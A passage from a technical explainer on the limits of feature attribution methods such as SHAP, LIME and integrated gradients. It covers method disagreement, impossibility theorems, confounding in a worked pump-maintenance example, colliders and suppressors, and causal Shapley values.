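A more basic check is to replace a neural network's weights with random numbers. The explanation should then change substantially, but for some methods that produce heat maps of images, such as guided backpropagation, it does not. Passing this check shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way.

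### Five choices that define an attribution

Two methods can both work as designed and still disagree about one prediction. Sarpong and Commey trace many of these disagreements to five choices.

| Choice | What somebody has to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the model's output is when a feature is "absent" | Take the missing temperature from any pump, or only from pumps with similar vibration |
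| Reference | What to compare the case with | The whole fleet, or recently serviced pumps |
| Path | How to move from the reference to the case | Change all the features together, or one after another |
| Perturbation distribution | Which variations of the case to try | Changes of 1 degree, or of 20 |
| Conservation rule | How to pass a network's output back through its layers | Credit every input to a unit, or only those that raised its output |

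Most methods involve only some of these choices. SHAP needs a value function and a reference, integrated gradients needs a reference and a path, and LIME needs a perturbation distribution. Conservation rules apply to methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides a neural network's output among the units in its last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, and so on back to the inputs.

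According to Sarpong and Commey, changing the integrated gradients reference from all zeros to the average case can reverse the sign of most features' attributions for the same prediction.

When features interact, their attributions depend on the path from the reference to the case. Suppose the score is 0.4 × A × B, with both features at 0 in the reference and at 1 in the case. Integrated gradients normally follows a straight line, raising both features together, and gives each 0.2. If the path raised A to 1 before raising B, the score would stay at 0 until B began to rise, and B would get all 0.4.

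The size of the variations matters when the output levels off. In one of Sarpong and Commey's examples, the output is $1 - e^{-5x}$ and the case being explained has $x = 1$. The output there is 0.993 higher than at the reference, $x = 0$, but the slope is only 0.034. A method based on the slope will rate the feature as almost irrelevant, while one that follows the path from the reference will give it the full 0.993. A small change to the feature would indeed have little effect on the output, but the feature is also the whole reason the output is high.

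Two conservation rules can divide a unit's output differently among its inputs, even though both sets of attributions add up to that output. If a unit receives +3 from one input and −1 from another and passes on 2, one rule gives the inputs +3 and −1, while another credits only the input that raised the output and gives them +2 and 0.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two explanations is correct usually makes no sense until someone specifies what the explanation should measure. Two methods can disagree because they measure different things, but also because of sampling error or because the software doesn't compute what the method's definition requires.

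### How often methods disagreed in 2022

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) focused on conflicts between explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. One recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards denying a loan in one explanation and against denying it in another.

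The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four based on gradients, the slopes of the model's output. For a neural network trained on seven features of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for at least some defendants. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

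Agreement was much higher in some settings. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when they explained an image classifier using whole regions of a picture as features. But two gradient-based methods that rated individual pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues for a median correlation below 0.5 across all methods and tasks. Krishna and colleagues do not report an overall median, and their results vary so much between settings that an overall median would mean little. Their figures also describe the models and software of 2022, so they are better evidence that methods can disagree than of how often they disagree now.

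In a second study, 25 participants compared pairs of explanations for the defendants model. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the case where the two rankings were most similar, but 68% of responses still said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When KernelSHAP was one of the two methods in a disagreement, participants chose it about two-thirds of the time. Their reasons were often general, such as a method's theory or how recent it was, and about a third of the time they preferred the explanation that matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements in their own work, only two mentioned measuring fidelity.

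### Whether agreement is evidence of fidelity

Several methods may list the same features because they share assumptions, so their agreement does not necessarily confirm the explanation. In the experiments by Krishna and colleagues, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients around the case, and integrated gradients with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This follows from their definitions, because the first pair measures slopes and the second multiplies slopes by the size of the input or its distance from a reference.

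For a linear model, SHAP and integrated gradients give identical attributions when both use the same average as their reference, so a second list adds no information. If both used the unrepresentative sample of 20 pumps from the earlier example, both would also contain the error that sample causes.

Teams can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between the methods to the training objective, which lets a team control how much they disagree. This might make the model simpler and easier to explain, but agreement alone would not be enough to show that the model is simpler.

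Explanations can disagree without having low fidelity. Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, study if-then rules as explanations. Two rules can each be accurate near the case they explain but give contradictory answers where they overlap, because a simple rule is often too general away from that case.

Agreement between methods is more informative when they involve different choices, since it suggests that the list of top features doesn't depend on those choices. Even then, somebody has to run the model to find out whether the listed features affect its output.

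### A test inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared agreement between methods with the measured effects of changing features. They studied one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. To get the features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expressed the layer's internal activity as 32,768 features, few of which are active at once.

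They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They then explained the probes with SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method. To measure the features' effects, they increased 116 of the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

For the more complex probe, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment therefore supports the view that agreement between methods is weak evidence about what the features do.

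This result is less clear evidence against SHAP, because the attributions explained the probes while the effects came from GPT-2 itself. One of the probes was linear, and SHAP's values are exact for a linear model, yet their correlation with the size of the effects was only 0.26. A mistake in explaining the probe can't account for the weak correlation, but the probe and GPT-2 may use the same features differently.

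The result for direction has a further problem. The researchers averaged each feature's signed attributions over 2,000 reviews. For the linear probe, this average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its average activity in those reviews and in 100 reference reviews. Both sets of reviews are random samples from the same collection, so the difference, including its sign, is largely due to chance.

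Explanations of single reviews avoid this averaging and are closer to what an operator sees. Among the features active in a review, SHAP's average correlation with the size of the effects was 0.20 for the linear probe and 0.08 for the other probe. Its average correlation with the direction of the effects was 0.14 and 0.09, respectively.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so they knew which features had changed. When they added a clause with an emotional word, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one about 79% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When they deleted such a word, SHAP did so only 52% of the time. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, which makes the cause hard to find.

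### A relevant feature with an attribution of zero

Some critics object to how SHAP is defined, not only to how well software computes it. In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang use a small decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up.

| Student | Humanities | Arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours, urban or non-urban | 1 | 1 | 1 |
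| Not honours, urban | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Not honours, non-urban | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The model predicts 1 for an honours student in the sciences from an urban household. Honours status is the only feature that guarantees this prediction whatever the other two are. With all 12 combinations of feature values equally likely, the reference prediction is about 1.42. SHAP nevertheless attributes 0 to honours status, +0.08 to the urban household and −0.50 to the sciences.

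The zero comes from effects that cancel out. In half of the possible orders, the field of study is added before honours status, so the student is already known to study sciences, and adding honours raises the average prediction from 0.5 to 1. In the other half, the student could still be an arts student. Some arts students have predictions of 4 or 7, so adding honours lowers the average prediction, by a mean of 0.5 across these orders.

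The objection depends on what counts as relevant. For Marques-Silva and Huang, a feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. SHAP instead measures how features move the output away from an average, and studying sciences helps explain why this student's prediction is below 1.42. A defender of SHAP can therefore reply that the two approaches explain different things.

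The example also treats the predicted classes as numbers and gives every combination equal weight. If SHAP explained whether the prediction is 1, instead of the predicted number, honours status would get +0.5 and the other features 0. The same would happen if the reference contained no arts students.

These replies don't justify the usual reading of the list. Removing honours status changes this student's prediction from 1 to 0, while changing only the household or only the field leaves it at 1. An operator who took an attribution of zero to mean "makes no difference" would be wrong. Some conflicts also remain when the output is just yes or no. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every non-constant yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features for several kinds of misleading score. The most common kind appeared in over 99% of the functions, but the complete reversal in the student example appeared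 in none.

### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result about questions such as "would the score rise if this pump ran slightly hotter?" The theorem covers additive methods that treat features separately when the model does, including SHAP and integrated gradients. It assumes that the reference includes values outside the range in question, and that the model could be almost any function, with its behaviour near the case unrelated to its behaviour elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks are flexible enough to meet the second assumption.

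Two invented models with temperature as their only feature show the idea of the proof. The reference is a pump at 60 degrees.

| Temperature | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (reference) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 75 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 80 (this pump) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 85 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Both models give the pump a temperature attribution of 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20. Around 80 degrees, however, A's score rises with temperature and B's falls. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any attribution and any two kinds of local behaviour. No rule for reading the attribution can tell them apart, so

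$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If the question is whether the score falls, sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering "yes" and specificity is the chance of correctly answering "no", each taken for the model where that chance is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and the theorem shows that no way of using the attribution to answer can guarantee a better combination.

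The guarantee has to hold for every possible model, and training doesn't pick models at random, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method's attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and the methods based on slopes sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

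In the test about raising or lowering a feature, a larger positive attribution was taken as a sign that raising the feature would increase the output. This interpretation can be wrong even for a linear model. The pump with no recent service had an attribution of −7.5 points for service, although adding a service would raise its score. An analyst who knows that the model is linear can recover the correct weight by dividing the attribution by the feature's distance from the reference average. Some of the poor results may therefore come from how the attributions were interpreted in the test, though operators may well interpret them the same way.

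The theorem is also narrower than some summaries suggest. SHAP meets its requirements, and the result concerns what users can infer from SHAP's output. It doesn't contradict the statement that a pump's temperature adds 20 points compared with the reference. Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

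Feature attributions can also fail for simpler models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to individual features fail.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then running the model to find out. This can take many runs when features change together. In their example, detecting whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features takes about 20,000 runs for a success rate above 90%. A question about one feature takes far fewer runs. To find out how the score depends on temperature near 80 degrees, software can run the model at every degree from 75 to 85 and plot the results. The plot would distinguish model A from model B, but it would show only how the model responds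 to temperature, not how heat affects the pump.

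## Why an attribution is not a causal account

The report on the pump with a 54% risk of failure attributes 7.5 points to a recent service. This describes the model correctly, but an engineer could take it as a reason to service pumps less often. Whether that would prevent failures depends on why crews service pumps and how servicing affects them, and the attribution shows neither.

### Three statements about one feature

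An engineer could infer three different statements from the line about servicing. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines such statements by the conditions that would make them false. In the table, $f$ is the model, $Y$ is the outcome (whether the pump fails) and $X_j$ is the feature. The notation $do(X_j = a)$, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that somebody sets the feature to $a$ rather than finding it at that value.

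| Statement | False if |
|---|---|
| The feature changed the model's output | $f(x)$ is the same whatever the value of $x_j$ |
| The feature carries information about the outcome | $P(Y \mid X_j) = P(Y)$ |
| Changing the feature would change the outcome | $P(Y \mid do(X_j = a)) = P(Y \mid do(X_j = b))$ for all values $a$ and $b$ |

Raskutti and colleagues also distinguish the information a feature carries on its own from the information it adds to the other features.

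Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, express the gap between an attribution and the effect of an action in two formulas. SHAP and LIME explain $f(x) - f_{\text{base}}$, the prediction minus the reference prediction. Somebody deciding whether to act needs

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a_1) - Y(a_0) \mid X = x]$$

where $Y(a_1)$ is the outcome if they act and $Y(a_0)$ is the outcome if they don't. The real outcome does not appear in the formula for attributions at all.

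Any of the three statements can be true when the others are false. A model that has memorised its training data might use a pump's serial number, which has nothing to do with failures. The age of the building might predict failures well but be missing from the model. If crews changed the oil in every pump on the same day, the date of the change could not help predict which pumps will fail, although stopping the oil changes might ruin them all.

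### The premise that fails

A recent service raised this pump's score, and the score accurately estimates the chance of failure. These two facts don't show that servicing raises the chance of failure, or that crews could lower it by servicing less.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. The argument needs a further premise, which people rarely state: if crews stopped servicing some pumps, those pumps would fail as often as the pumps that now go without service. This would be true if serviced and unserviced pumps were alike in everything else that affects failure, which statisticians call exchangeability. Exchangeability does not hold when crews choose which pumps to service based on the pumps' condition.

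### The pump in full

Suppose half the pumps in the fleet have internal wear that no sensor records and that is unrelated to vibration and temperature. Crews notice the wear when they work on the pumps, and service the worn ones far more often.

| | Share of fleet | Share serviced | Failure risk with service | Failure risk without service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn | 50% | 80% | 39% | 50% |
| Not worn | 50% | 20% | 9% | 10% |

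Servicing lowers the risk in both groups, by 11 points for worn pumps and by 1 point for the others.

In a fleet of 1,000 pumps, crews service 500, of which 400 are worn and 100 are not. Of the serviced pumps, 156 worn and 9 unworn ones fail, for a failure rate of 33%. Of the 500 unserviced pumps, 100 are worn and 400 are not, and 50 worn and 40 unworn ones fail, for a rate of 18%. The model has no data on wear, so its weight for servicing is the difference between these two rates, 0.15. Because half the fleet was serviced, SHAP attributes half of that weight, or +7.5 points, to servicing for each serviced pump.

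If crews serviced every pump, 195 of the 500 worn pumps and 45 of the 500 others would fail, for a total of 240. If crews serviced none, 250 worn pumps and 50 others would fail, for a total of 300. Servicing every pump instead of none would therefore cut the failure rate by 6 percentage points.

The two calculations use the same failure rates and differ only in how they weight them. With $w$ for wear and $s$ for service,

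$$P(\text{fail} \mid s) = \sum_w P(\text{fail} \mid s, w)\,P(w \mid s)$$

$$P(\text{fail} \mid do(s)) = \sum_w P(\text{fail} \mid s, w)\,P(w)$$

The top formula weights the rates by the share of worn pumps among those that crews chose to service, which is 80%. The bottom formula uses the share in the whole fleet, which is 50%, because servicing every pump would not make more of them worn. Wear is a confounder, a variable that affects both the feature and the outcome.

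Servicing lowered the serviced pumps' failure rate by 9 points, from 42% to 33%. But many more of these pumps are worn, so even without servicing, their failure rate would have been 24 points above the 18% for unserviced pumps. The 15-point difference reflected in the model's weight combines the two (24 − 9 = 15).

An operator who acts on the attribution would see the scores improve while the pumps got worse.

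| Policy | Average score from the model | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Service no pumps | 18% | 30% |
| Service every pump | 33% | 24% |

The same is true of pumps like the one at 54%. Deleting the service from its record lowers the score to 39%. If vibration and temperature add the same amounts to the risk of worn and unworn pumps, skipping the service would have raised the risk to 63%.

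The checks in the earlier sections would not detect this. Reruns give consistent results, retraining on more data from the same fleet would give the same weight, and the attribution matches what the model computes. The predictions are also calibrated until the servicing policy changes. Raskutti and colleagues note more generally that a conclusion about a feature can be stable and still consistently concern the wrong kind of relevance.

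### Customers who report bugs

The SHAP documentation contains a warning about this mistake. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate 10,000 customers of a subscription service and train a model to predict who will renew. Because they wrote the simulation, they know the true effect of each feature and can compare it with the SHAP values.

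| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None | Customers who need the product report more bugs and also renew more |
| Discount | Larger discount, fewer renewals | Small increase | Sales staff give larger discounts to customers who need the product less |
| Advertising spend | More spending, more renewals | None | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal |
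| Sales calls | Increase, but too small | Increase | Calls lead to other interactions, which take part of the credit |
| Regional economy | Better economy, more renewals | Same as the pattern | None, because the economy is unrelated to the other causes |

Like wear, the customer's need for the product has a large influence but is missing from the data. In the simulation's code, one extra unit of need, about one standard deviation, directly multiplies the odds of renewal by about 3.5. Raising the discount from zero to the maximum of 50% multiplies them by only about 1.2, so the model's pattern for discounts mostly reflects who gets them.

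The finding on bugs looks absurd, so somebody would probably question it before acting on it. The finding on advertising is more dangerous because it looks reasonable. Dillon and colleagues point out that a company could raise its advertising budget because of it and discover the mistake only when renewals did not increase.

The advertising error is also easier to fix, because the data include its confounders, monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade. The model had both variables, but its training favoured simple solutions, so it relied on advertising spend, which summarises both. Dillon and colleagues correct the error with double machine learning. This method trains one model to predict advertising spend from the possible confounders and another to predict renewal from the same variables, then tests whether the two models' prediction errors are correlated. They found no evidence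 that advertising affects renewal (p = 0.85).

For discounts, the same method estimated a large negative effect, although the true effect is positive. The method can adjust only for variables in the data, which don't include need. Moving from SHAP to a method designed for causal questions therefore doesn't help if the main confounder is missing.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the best-known real case, which comes from a project in the mid-1990s. Project researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

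A less accurate system with readable rules learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was a real pattern in the data. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have taken away the care that had lowered their risk.

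The asthma case differs from the pump case, where wear causes both servicing and failure. Having asthma leads to intensive care, which in turn affects the outcome. The decision was whether to admit a patient, not whether to change the asthma, and the prediction "low risk" held only for patients who got the usual care. An attribution can therefore mislead even when the operator does not intend to change the listed feature, if acting on the prediction changes how that feature leads to the outcome.

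The team chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They assumed the neural networks had learned it too, and they worried mainly about similar patterns that nobody had found. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 patients from the project and again found that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and they suspect these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

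Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) notes that the original model suits health insurers, who need to predict deaths under existing care, but must be repaired before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Repairing it requires medical knowledge, because these data contain few asthma patients who did not receive the extra care.

The usual account of this case, that intensive care lowered the death rate among people with asthma, is itself a causal claim. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds a second explanation, that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. In later hospital data, intensive care does not seem to be the reason. Cleveland Clinic's *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality* describes an analysis of patients with pneumonia and other infections. Those with asthma had 59% lower adjusted odds of dying in hospital,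 but also 20% lower odds of going to intensive care. Perhaps doctors admit people with asthma for milder infections, which would lower the death rate among those in hospital. Clinicians found the intensive-care explanation convincing because it fits what they know, but an attribution can't confirm either that explanation or the idea that asthma protects people.

### Features that cancel noise

A feature can get a large attribution without being related to the outcome through a confounder or in any other way. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simulation, the glucose reading is

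$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In the simulated population, 15% have diabetes, and breakfast has no connection with who has it.

A good model still uses breakfast size, because it helps interpret the reading. The formula implies that a patient with a reading of 120 has about a 74% chance of having diabetes after a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate, but about an 11% chance after one with 40 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the reading. A large breakfast therefore gets a negative attribution. An operator might conclude that large breakfasts protect against diabetes, or at least that people who eat them have diabetes less often, but both conclusions are false.

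When a model predicts diabetes from a glucose reading and whether the patient ate breakfast, breakfast is a suppressor, a feature that helps the model remove noise from another feature. The glucose reading is a collider because both breakfast and diabetes affect it, and two unrelated causes of a collider become related once its value is known. Similarly, if a factory sensor picks up vibration from both a pump and the floor, a good model subtracts the floor's vibration, and the report lists "high floor vibration" as lowering the pump's risk.

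*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) notes that several popular attribution methods systematically give credit to suppressors, which are unrelated to the outcome on their own, even for linear problems. Some researchers consider this a defect and want methods to give such features no credit. A defender can reply that the model does use breakfast, so a list without it would have lower fidelity. Both positions are reasonable, but the first is about whether the feature is related to the outcome, and the second is about whether the model uses it.

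Collider effects can also reverse the sign of the attribution for a feature that matters. In another simulation by Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index (BMI) is associated with more diabetes when considered alone, but gets negative Shapley values once the model also has two blood-sugar measurements. A doctor would probably notice that mistake, but an engineer might not notice the equivalent for one of 300 sensor features.

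Adding more features to a model can therefore remove one error and create another.

| Role of the added variable | Example | Result of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder, which affects both the feature and the outcome | Wear affects servicing and failure | Removes a false link |
| Mediator, which lies between the feature and the outcome | Sales calls lead to interactions, which lead to renewals | Hides part of a real effect |
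| Collider, which both the feature and the outcome affect | Breakfast and diabetes affect the glucose reading | Creates a false link |

Dillon and colleagues advise adjusting for a variable when in doubt, because leaving out a confounder can suggest effects that don't exist, whereas adjusting for too much tends to hide or split real ones. The breakfast example is an exception, since adjusting for glucose suggests an effect that doesn't exist. For double machine learning, they do say to exclude variables that the feature affects, which would rule out glucose, but an analyst has to know which variables those are before applying the rule.

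An attribution for an image may not even show that the model learned to use the highlighted feature. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the data. In one, 80% of dog photos and 20% of cat photos had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had one, and in the third, none did. Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test photos in all three cases. Whether a test photo had the watermark explained over 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while how the watermark was split between cats and dogs in training explained at most 3%.

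The networks trained on the uneven version relied on the watermark, since their accuracy fell sharply on photos where it was no longer a clue. But the heat maps did not distinguish these networks well from the others. Clark and colleagues also found that watermarks got much less importance when bright pixels had low numerical values instead of high ones. Part of the result therefore depends on how the pixels are coded, and the result may not carry over to tabular data.

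### True to the model or true to the data

Shapley values need a value for the model's output when some features are missing, and there are two main ways to define it. For a group $S$ of known features,

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

where $\bar S$ is the group of missing features. The marginal version fills them in from any case in the reference population. The conditional version uses only cases that match the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only if the features are independent.

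Suppose inspectors start recording wear, and the data team retrains the model with it. The new model reproduces the four failure rates in the fleet table. The expected scores for a worn pump that was recently serviced, averaged over vibration and temperature, are as follows.

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Recent service | 24% | 33% |
| Wear | 44.5% | 41.2% |
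| Both | 39% | 39% |

When only service is known, the marginal version draws wear from the whole fleet, where half the pumps are worn. The conditional version draws it from serviced pumps, 80% of which are worn. Averaged over the two orders, the marginal attribution for service is half of [(24 − 25.5) + (39 − 44.5)], or −3.5 points. The conditional one is half of [(33 − 25.5) + (39 − 41.2)], or +2.65 points. The two attributions have opposite signs for the same model and pump. The conditional one is positive because knowing that a pump was serviced suggests that it is worn.

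Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version on causal grounds. They separate the real features of an object from the numbers entered into the program. The entered numbers cause the program's output, whatever the causal relations among the real features. Changing one number while leaving the others alone is an intervention, and the marginal version describes its average effect. An attribution can therefore be a causal account of the computation. Janzing and colleagues are explicit that the output is not a property of the outside world. However, the usual name for these attributions, "interventional" Shapley values, can suggest that they describe the effect of changing the pump itself, when they describe only the effect of changing its record.

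The conditional version can also credit a feature that the model ignores. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example, in which a linear model was trained to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. BMI was not an input, but it got a conditional attribution because it is correlated with inputs such as waist size. This could help an auditor who suspects that a model relies indirectly on a feature the developers deliberately left out.

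Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional rankings depends on the purpose, and support this with two experiments. For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's top-ranked features to average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much more when they followed the marginal rankings, which are "true to the model". For cancer data, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional rankings, which are "true to the data", found more of the 40 when used with a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group.

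Neither experiment shows that the version it favoured finds causes in general. The loan test measured the model's score, not whether applicants would repay. In the gene test, the conditional version helped by sharing credit among correlated genes, which gives credit to causal genes that the model left out, but also to non-causal genes correlated with them. Marginal values did about as well with a different model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to train, while the conditional values took hours to calculate.

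Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values a catch-22. The marginal version runs the model on impossible combinations of inputs. The conditional version needs a separate model of how the features are related, and its results depend on which features the analyst includes. Suppose a score is 0.4 when A and B are both present and 0 otherwise, and that A and B are independent and each present in half of all cases. For a case with both, the conditional version gives A and B 0.15 each. If the analyst adds an exact copy of B to the list, A gets 0.167 and B gets 0.067, although the scores have not changed.

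Both versions give the same result for the original pump model, which has no data on wear. Vibration, temperature and service are independent of one another, so service gets +7.5 points either way. An attribution that is "true to the data" reflects the correlations in the data, and in these data serviced pumps do fail more often.

### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Several methods add causal knowledge to the calculation, usually as a graph in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the output for a group of known features as

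$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

Setting a feature in the calculation changes the features it affects but not its causes. In the pump model with wear, setting the service leaves wear as it was, which gives the 24% from the marginal column. Setting wear changes how often crews service the pump, which gives the 41.2% from the conditional column. The attribution to service is then half of (24 − 25.5) + (39 − 41.2), or −1.85 points.

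The method also separates direct from indirect effects. In a model of bike rentals, Heskes and colleagues compare a day in October with one in December, both at about 13 degrees and with about 6,100 to 6,200 predicted rentals. Marginal values attribute both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal values also credit the season, because it affects temperature, and so reflect that 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

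An asymmetric variant uses only the orders that add causes before their effects. For the pump, wear would always come before service, so service would get 39 − 41.2 = −2.2 points. Other variants give credit to the graph's arrows instead of the features, as *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) describes.

Heskes and colleagues require the user to supply a rough causal order of the features rather than a complete graph. For each group of features at the same level, the user must also say whether they are correlated because of a shared cause or because they affect one another. If this information is wrong, the attributions will be wrong too. The method also still explains the model's prediction. Applied to the original pump model, it would again give service +7.5 points, because the hidden wear is not one of the features and no arrow in the graph could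 lead to it.

Martin and Haufe designed their variant, cc-Shapley, to remove the false links that colliders create. It measures how much a feature tells us about the real outcome when the other features have been set by intervention:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

This variant gives breakfast zero because, if somebody could set a patient's glucose to 120 directly, the size of the breakfast would carry no information about diabetes. Glucose keeps its credit, although lowering it would not remove diabetes in this simulation. That suits a doctor who wants a diagnosis, but not somebody who wants to know what to change. For the worn pump with wear recorded, the variant gives service +2.65 points, because it removes the effect of colliders but not of confounders. It also assumes a known causal graph with no hidden confounders.

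Georgiades and Varnava start from the actions instead. The user lists the possible actions, the method estimates their joint effect on the real outcome, and Shapley's rule divides that effect among them. If servicing is the only action, the answer is the effect of servicing. A related score ranks the features that make an effect larger or smaller. In data on a Pennsylvania bonus for unemployed people who found work, having exactly one dependent ranked 13th for predicting how long people stayed unemployed but second for explaining differences in the bonus's effect.

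The two rankings measure different things, so some disagreement is expected. The estimates behind the second ranking were also unstable. Over five reruns with different random splits of the data, the estimated effect of the bonus for one typical person averaged −0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with −0.07 in the run used in the paper's main charts. A high rank for the number of dependents does not mean that changing that number would shorten anybody's unemployment.

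### What would support a causal claim

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment. Suppose a company takes 2,000 pumps and services half of them, chosen at random. Because crews no longer choose which pumps to service, about half the pumps in each group are worn, even though nobody has measured wear. About 24% of the serviced pumps and 30% of the others should fail. With 1,000 pumps per group, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 6 ± 4 percentage points, so the company could conclude that servicing helps. With 100 per group, the margin would be about ± 12 points, and the serviced pumps could easily fail more often by chance.

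Such trials are not always acceptable. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care at random just to get better data, and a company may not want to leave worn pumps unserviced. Dillon and colleagues describe partial substitutes. A company can encourage a randomly chosen group of people to take an action without requiring it, compare sites that adopt a new practice at different times, or compare cases just above and just below a cut-off. For example, if crews serviced every pump with more than 5,000 running hours, pumps at 4,990 and 5,010 hours should be nearly alike apart from the service.

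Without randomisation, the claim needs a causal graph that somebody can defend and data on the variables that the graph shows to be necessary. With wear recorded, an analyst can compare serviced and unserviced pumps within each wear group and weight the results by the size of the groups. This gives the correct reduction of 6 points. Georgiades and Varnava list the assumptions behind such estimates, which for the pump would be as follows:

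- "Service" means the same job each time, and the records show correctly who got it.
- No unrecorded factor affects both servicing and failure.
- Crews leave some worn pumps unserviced and service some that are not worn. If they serviced every worn pump, no data would show how those pumps do without it.
- Servicing one pump does not affect another, for example by shifting load to it during the work.

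The data alone cannot establish the second assumption, so it has to come from people who know the plant. If they disagree, the analyst can repeat the calculation with each version of the graph. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* mentions a study of COVID-19 and social conditions that considered three plausible graphs.

Adjusting for a poorly measured confounder may not remove enough of the bias. Suppose inspectors classify 90% of worn pumps and 90% of unworn pumps correctly, while crews respond to the actual wear. Adjusting for the inspectors' records then gives an estimate that servicing raises the failure rate by 3.8 points. This is closer to the truth than the original 15, but it still has the wrong sign. If crews instead decided which pumps to service from the inspectors' records alone, adjusting for those records would give the right answer even though some of the records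 are wrong. An analyst therefore needs to know what crews base their servicing decisions on before trusting an estimate.

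## What readers infer from a plausible attribution

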